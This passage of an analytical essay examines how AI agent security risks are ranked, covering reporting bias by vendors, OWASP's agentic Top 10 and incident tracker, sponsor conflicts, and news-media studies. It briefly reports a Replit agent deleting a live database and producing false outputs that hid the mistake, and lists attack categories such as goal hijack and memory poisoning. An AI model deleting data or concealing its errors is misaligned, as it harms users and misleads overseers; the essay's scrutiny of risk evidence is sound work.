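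Other explanations could produce much the same figures:

- *Firms see their customers.* Security software reports attacks on the computers it runs on, and few charities buy it. The firm may simply not know about the others. That is still a result of who pays, but giving charities free software would fix it better than asking editors to be fairer.
- *Analysts like novelty.* An analyst may write up a clever attack because colleagues will admire the work, with no thought of sales. The researchers accept this less cynical reading and say the results would be similar.
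- *The usual suspects may be guilty.* China, Russia and Iran have large hacking programmes, and they may really carry out most of the attacks.

In the Tropic Trooper case, at least one firm seems to have known about the activists. PwC's report, one of the five, left them out even though it cited earlier Citizen Lab research on the group. The researchers acknowledge that none of this is conclusive and that they can't establish the cause.

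The researchers also have interests. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which produced much of the independent evidence and all three case studies. Several foundations that support work on civil society paid for the research, and the paper ends by urging foundations to fund more of it. The researchers openly say that the independent centres also choose which cases to report, and that they choose cases involving civil society. These interests and choices don't make the counts wrong, and the dataset is public, but neither the vendors' reports nor the centres' are a neutral sample.

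The likely equivalent for agents is a small organisation that uses an ordinary agent and has no security supplier. If the agent emails a dentist's patient records to the wrong address, no vendor is monitoring it, and the story wouldn't help a vendor impress a bank's security chief.

### How uneven reporting distorts a ranking

A ranking of threats can be badly wrong even if every report behind it is accurate. Suppose companies have 1,000 incidents involving agents in a year. All the numbers in this table are invented.

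| Threat | Incidents | Share of incidents | Chance of a public report | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own mistakes | 600 | 60% | 2% | 12 | 16% |
| Hijacked agents | 300 | 30% | 20% | 60 | 78% |
| Criminals using agents | 100 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 6% |

Companies might keep mistakes quiet out of embarrassment, while researchers publish hijackings because they find them interesting. A manager who divided $100 in proportion to the reports of each threat would spend $78 on hijacking and $16 on the threat that causes most incidents. Reading ten times as many reports wouldn't correct this, because the proportions would be the same.

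To correct the picture, the manager has to divide each threat's share of reports, *s*, by its chance of a public report, *r*:

true share of threat *i* = (*sᵢ* / *rᵢ*) / Σ (*sⱼ* / *rⱼ*)

Estimating each type's share of incidents requires only the relative chances that each type becomes public. A hijacking is 10 times as likely as a mistake to become public, and a criminal use is 2.5 times as likely. Dividing the 12 reports of mistakes by 1, the 60 of hijackings by 10 and the 5 of criminal uses by 2.5 gives 12, 6 and 2, which are 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. Estimating the number of incidents would require the absolute chances.

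A wrong guess about the chances distorts the corrected shares a lot, though. If the manager thought 4% of mistakes became public instead of 2%, the corrected shares would be 43%, 43% and 14%, and mistakes would no longer look like the biggest problem. There is also no correction that can recover a threat that never becomes public.

Researchers therefore need to estimate how often each kind of incident stays hidden. A group of companies could let a researcher compare their full incident logs with public reports. A researcher could also estimate the total from the overlap between two databases. If one has 40 incidents of some kind, the other has 30, and they share 12, the total is roughly 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. This works only if the databases collect incidents independently. If both copy from the same news stories, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

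A budget also has to account for how much each incident costs. If each hijacking in the example cost five times as much as a mistake, hijackings would do more total damage despite being half as common. In that case, the reports would have pointed to the right priority by luck.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the ten most serious security risks in various kinds of software. In December 2025 it released an important list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Jason Rebholz runs Evoke Security, an agent security company that is one of OWASP's sponsors. He recalled that OWASP's research was "one of the only resources that existed" when he began working on the subject.

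Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario led the development of OWASP's list of ten agent risks and introduced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), which names real cases for six of them. OWASP also keeps a public tracker of agent incidents, and a contributor's edits from September 2025 show 13 entries (almogbhl, 2025, *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md*). The last column below counts how many of the 13 had a label matching each risk. The matching is approximate because an entry can have several labels and most labels came from an older scheme.

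| Rank and risk | What goes wrong | Case named at launch | Tracker entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent an attacker's goal | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot | 4 |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use | Amazon Q | 3 |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent obtains more access than it should have | None | 2 |
| 4. Supply chain | An outside tool or component changes what the agent does | GitHub MCP exploit | 3 |
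| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT | 4 |
| 6. Memory poisoning | False information in memory affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack | 0 |
| 7. Insecure communication | An attacker fakes or alters messages between agents | None | 2 |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | None | 0 |
| 9. Misplaced human trust | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | None | 1 |
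| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Replit database deletion | 2 |

The ranking and the tracker agree fairly well, with the top five risks accounting for 16 of the 21 matches. But the tracker's 13 entries are far too few to rank ten risks, and the same OWASP initiative produced both the tracker and the list, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

The launch post called the risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". That was partly true. A Replit coding agent deleted a live database, then produced false outputs that hid the mistake. But EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Security discovered, and it had no known victims. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrated the four risks that had no named case with scenarios that identify no victim or date. The full list may cite more cases.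 A demonstration is a good reason to fix a flaw, but it doesn't show how often attackers exploit the flaw.

The tracker also used the term "agent incident" loosely. It included ToolShell, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software that an attacker could exploit without fooling any AI model. When Google's Gemini CLI misunderstood an instruction and wiped a user's files, the tracker labelled this unexpected code execution. It gave attacks the same label, so anyone counting labels would miss that the agent had made a mistake.

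### Who wrote the list and who pays

OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors. Keren Katz, one of the leads, managed AI security at Tenable, a security vendor. John Sotiropoulos was head of AI security at Kainos, an IT company. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the wider project's board, was chief product officer at the security vendor Exabeam.

A board of 11 outside experts reviewed the work. Six worked for Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Cisco or Zenity, which sell AI, security or both. Three came from NIST or Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The team also consulted organisations that mostly buy such products, including Airbus, JPMorgan and the pest-control company Rentokil. Buyers have little reason to want an inflated list, so consulting them was a safeguard, although it isn't clear how much their input changed the list.

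Sponsors pay OWASP between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, depending on their size and sponsorship level. The top price would buy ten primary ads in Ben's Bites. OWASP welcomed eight companies in March, including NeuralTrust and Straiker (OWASP, 2026), and announced Evoke and three others in September (OWASP, 2026). Earlier supporters on its sponsor list include the AI security companies Lakera and TrojAI. The money covers operations and outreach, according to OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page, which also carries Straiker's claim that its product detects threats with 99% accuracy.

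In *Become A Sponsor*, OWASP says it is committed to "industry neutrality", and no single sponsor could easily dictate a ranking at these prices. The staff time that vendors contribute is probably worth more than the fees. As with AI newsletters, the likelier problem is that nearly all the sponsors share an interest in companies seeing agent risk as something to buy protection against.

Vendors quickly used OWASP's list in their marketing. In a comment OWASP published with the launch, a director at the security company HUMAN said these were the threats it had been "preparing the industry for" and named its product. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* includes another vendor's boast that the list cites two of its discoveries. A vendor can therefore find a flaw, have it used as evidence for an entry on the list, and then cite the list to sell a defence. Each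 step may be honest, and the flaw may be serious, but a customer could mistake the list for independent confirmation of the vendor's research.

The launch post, the press release and Sotiropoulos's slides don't explain how the team ranked the ten risks. The slides describe the aim as combining real incidents with experts' views but give no formula. That makes it hard to tell whether tool misuse ranks above cascading failures because it is more common, more damaging or more familiar to the participants.

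### When OWASP compared votes with incidents

OWASP has been more open about how it made a related list, which covers applications built on language models in general. For the 2026 edition, published in August, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that interviewed Wilson.

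Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning wrong answers that look credible, finished seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

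The choice of weights partly determined the ranking. The published accounts don't explain how the project scored each risk, but a weighted average of ranks can illustrate the effect. If prompt injection ranked 1st in the vote and 11th in the incidents, and misinformation ranked 9th and 2nd, OWASP's weights would give prompt injection a score of 3.5 and misinformation 7.25, where lower is more serious. Equal weights would give them 6 and 5.5, putting misinformation ahead. In this example, prompt injection stays ahead only if the vote gets at least 53% of the weight.

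OWASP reasonably argued that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule a vote by hundreds of practitioners. It explained the low count for prompt injection by saying that teams fight it hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could well be right, and if it is, teams still need those defences despite the low count.

But people could use the same explanation to dismiss contrary evidence about almost any feared risk. A low count could also mean that attackers succeed without anyone noticing, that companies keep quiet, or that practitioners overrate the threat. These possibilities predict different things. If defences are stopping many attacks, companies' logs should contain many blocked attempts, and organisations with weak defences should suffer more successful attacks. Security vendors have much of that data and could publish it.

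The argument also seems to conflict with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Both could be true if companies now limit the damage a fooled model can do, as the list recommends. In that case, tight permissions deserve more credit than products that detect malicious text.

Misinformation may have done badly in the vote because the voters were security staff, who deal with attackers. Many of them would regard a wrong answer as a quality problem for another team. But when an agent acts on its own wrong answer, the company has an incident even if no attacker was involved.

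A larger collection of incidents could eventually test the agentic list in the same way, though uneven reporting would distort that test too. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* already has more than 7,000 entries and links them to OWASP's categories.

### The risks that news media cover

Journalists emphasise different risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects into existing risk categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include lost jobs and inequality, were the most common. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as overreliance, received less attention.

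Left-leaning American outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks most, while right-leaning ones gave the most attention to people using AI maliciously. The outlets a security manager reads could therefore affect which of these risks seem more pressing, although the study didn't measure readers' beliefs.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier version by the same researchers, covered 27 countries and used its own categories. Societal risks came first, followed by legal risks and harmful content, while existential risks were fifth of six and environmental risks last. Environmental risk was in the top category in the later version, mostly because that version combined it with jobs. Rankings like these, including OWASP's, depend heavily on how risks are grouped into categories.

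Existential risk ranked low, which is some evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction had crowded out everything else in the news, at least up to October 2024. But the researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the larger study and 17.5% for the smaller one, largely because of paywalls, so specialist and subscription outlets are probably missing more often than free ones.

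Neither study covers agents in much depth, and few companies were using them when the data ended. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face alone must have changed the coverage. The differences from OWASP's list are also partly justified, because newspapers serve citizens, who may lose their jobs to AI, while OWASP serves engineers, who can't prevent job losses through technical changes such as restricting an agent's permissions.

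### Risks that nobody sells a product against

If vendors shape the lists, risks without a matching product should receive less attention. Rogue agents, the last risk on OWASP's list, may be an example. NeuralTrust, one of the sponsors, advertises controls for deployed agents that cover the other nine risks but not this one, although it offers to test for all ten before deployment.

Rogue behaviour's last place on a list of ten is weak evidence of neglect. It was still included, and the order may reflect a judgement that it was rarer than hijacking. Commercial interests evidently didn't keep the subject out, since vendors also sell products to counter it. HUMAN's comment at the launch included "rogue autonomous behaviors" among the threats its product addresses.

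Misbehaviour by models inside AI companies is a better example. A bank can buy software to monitor its own agents, but not OpenAI's experimental models during training. The only possible customers for that kind of monitoring are a few AI companies, which mostly build their own. Outsiders are still at risk, as Hugging Face discovered in July. METR, which reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, doesn't depend on selling a security product to those outsiders.

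No published study seems to have measured whether this risk gets less attention than it deserves. The Hugging Face story got plenty of coverage, but a spectacular incident can attract the press for a month without changing what vendors investigate the rest of the year. Someone could adapt Maschmeyer and colleagues' method to compare how often vendors' and independent researchers' reports on agents discuss misbehaviour in training or internal testing. The independent researchers would be biased towards discussing such misbehaviour, since many of their funders worry about losing control of AI.

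Some remedies also have no seller because they cost nothing. For example, a company can often reduce its risk most by not giving an agent access to the payments system. NeuralTrust does describe OWASP's principle of "Least Agency", which means granting an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objected in ReversingLabs' article that restricting AI systems also stops them from finding and repairing their own weaknesses. That may matter for an agent that maintains software, but it doesn't seem to apply to one that drafts invoices.

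### The case for informal channels

It would be a mistake to respond to all this by waiting for official sources, which can be slow. According to OWASP's launch release, its list followed more than a year of research, review and refinement. Aim Security published EchoLeak in June 2025, six months before the list appeared, and companies using Copilot needed to know about it then. TBPN was discussing the Hugging Face break-in the day after OpenAI confirmed its part in it.

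Informal channels are also good at correcting mistakes, though social media spreads bad figures just as quickly. Critics on social media, rather than the trade press, discredited the MIT ransomware paper. They succeeded largely because the paper cited its sources and anyone could look them up.

Vendors see attacks that would otherwise stay hidden. According to the tracker, security companies discovered eight of its 13 entries, and the best figure on APT28's targets in Maschmeyer and colleagues' study came from a security firm. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that free commercial reports benefit everyone, and they blame the firms for omitting information rather than inventing it. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reporting was "a great and rich source of information on threats".

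Users sometimes report problems that vendors miss. All eight discoveries credited to security companies were attacks or flaws that an attacker could exploit. The two clear cases of agents making destructive mistakes on their own, Replit's and Gemini CLI's, came from other sources. For Replit, the tracker linked to a blog by SaaStr, the business whose database the agent had deleted. For Gemini CLI, it linked to a public bug report.

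Anyone can propose an addition to the tracker. In May 2026, a GitHub user pointed out in *ASI Tracker* (ppcvote, 2026) that the tracker had no entries about agents that trade cryptocurrency, and submitted three. OWASP could invite more submissions by asking companies that use agents to report their mistakes anonymously, including those no vendor would want to write about.
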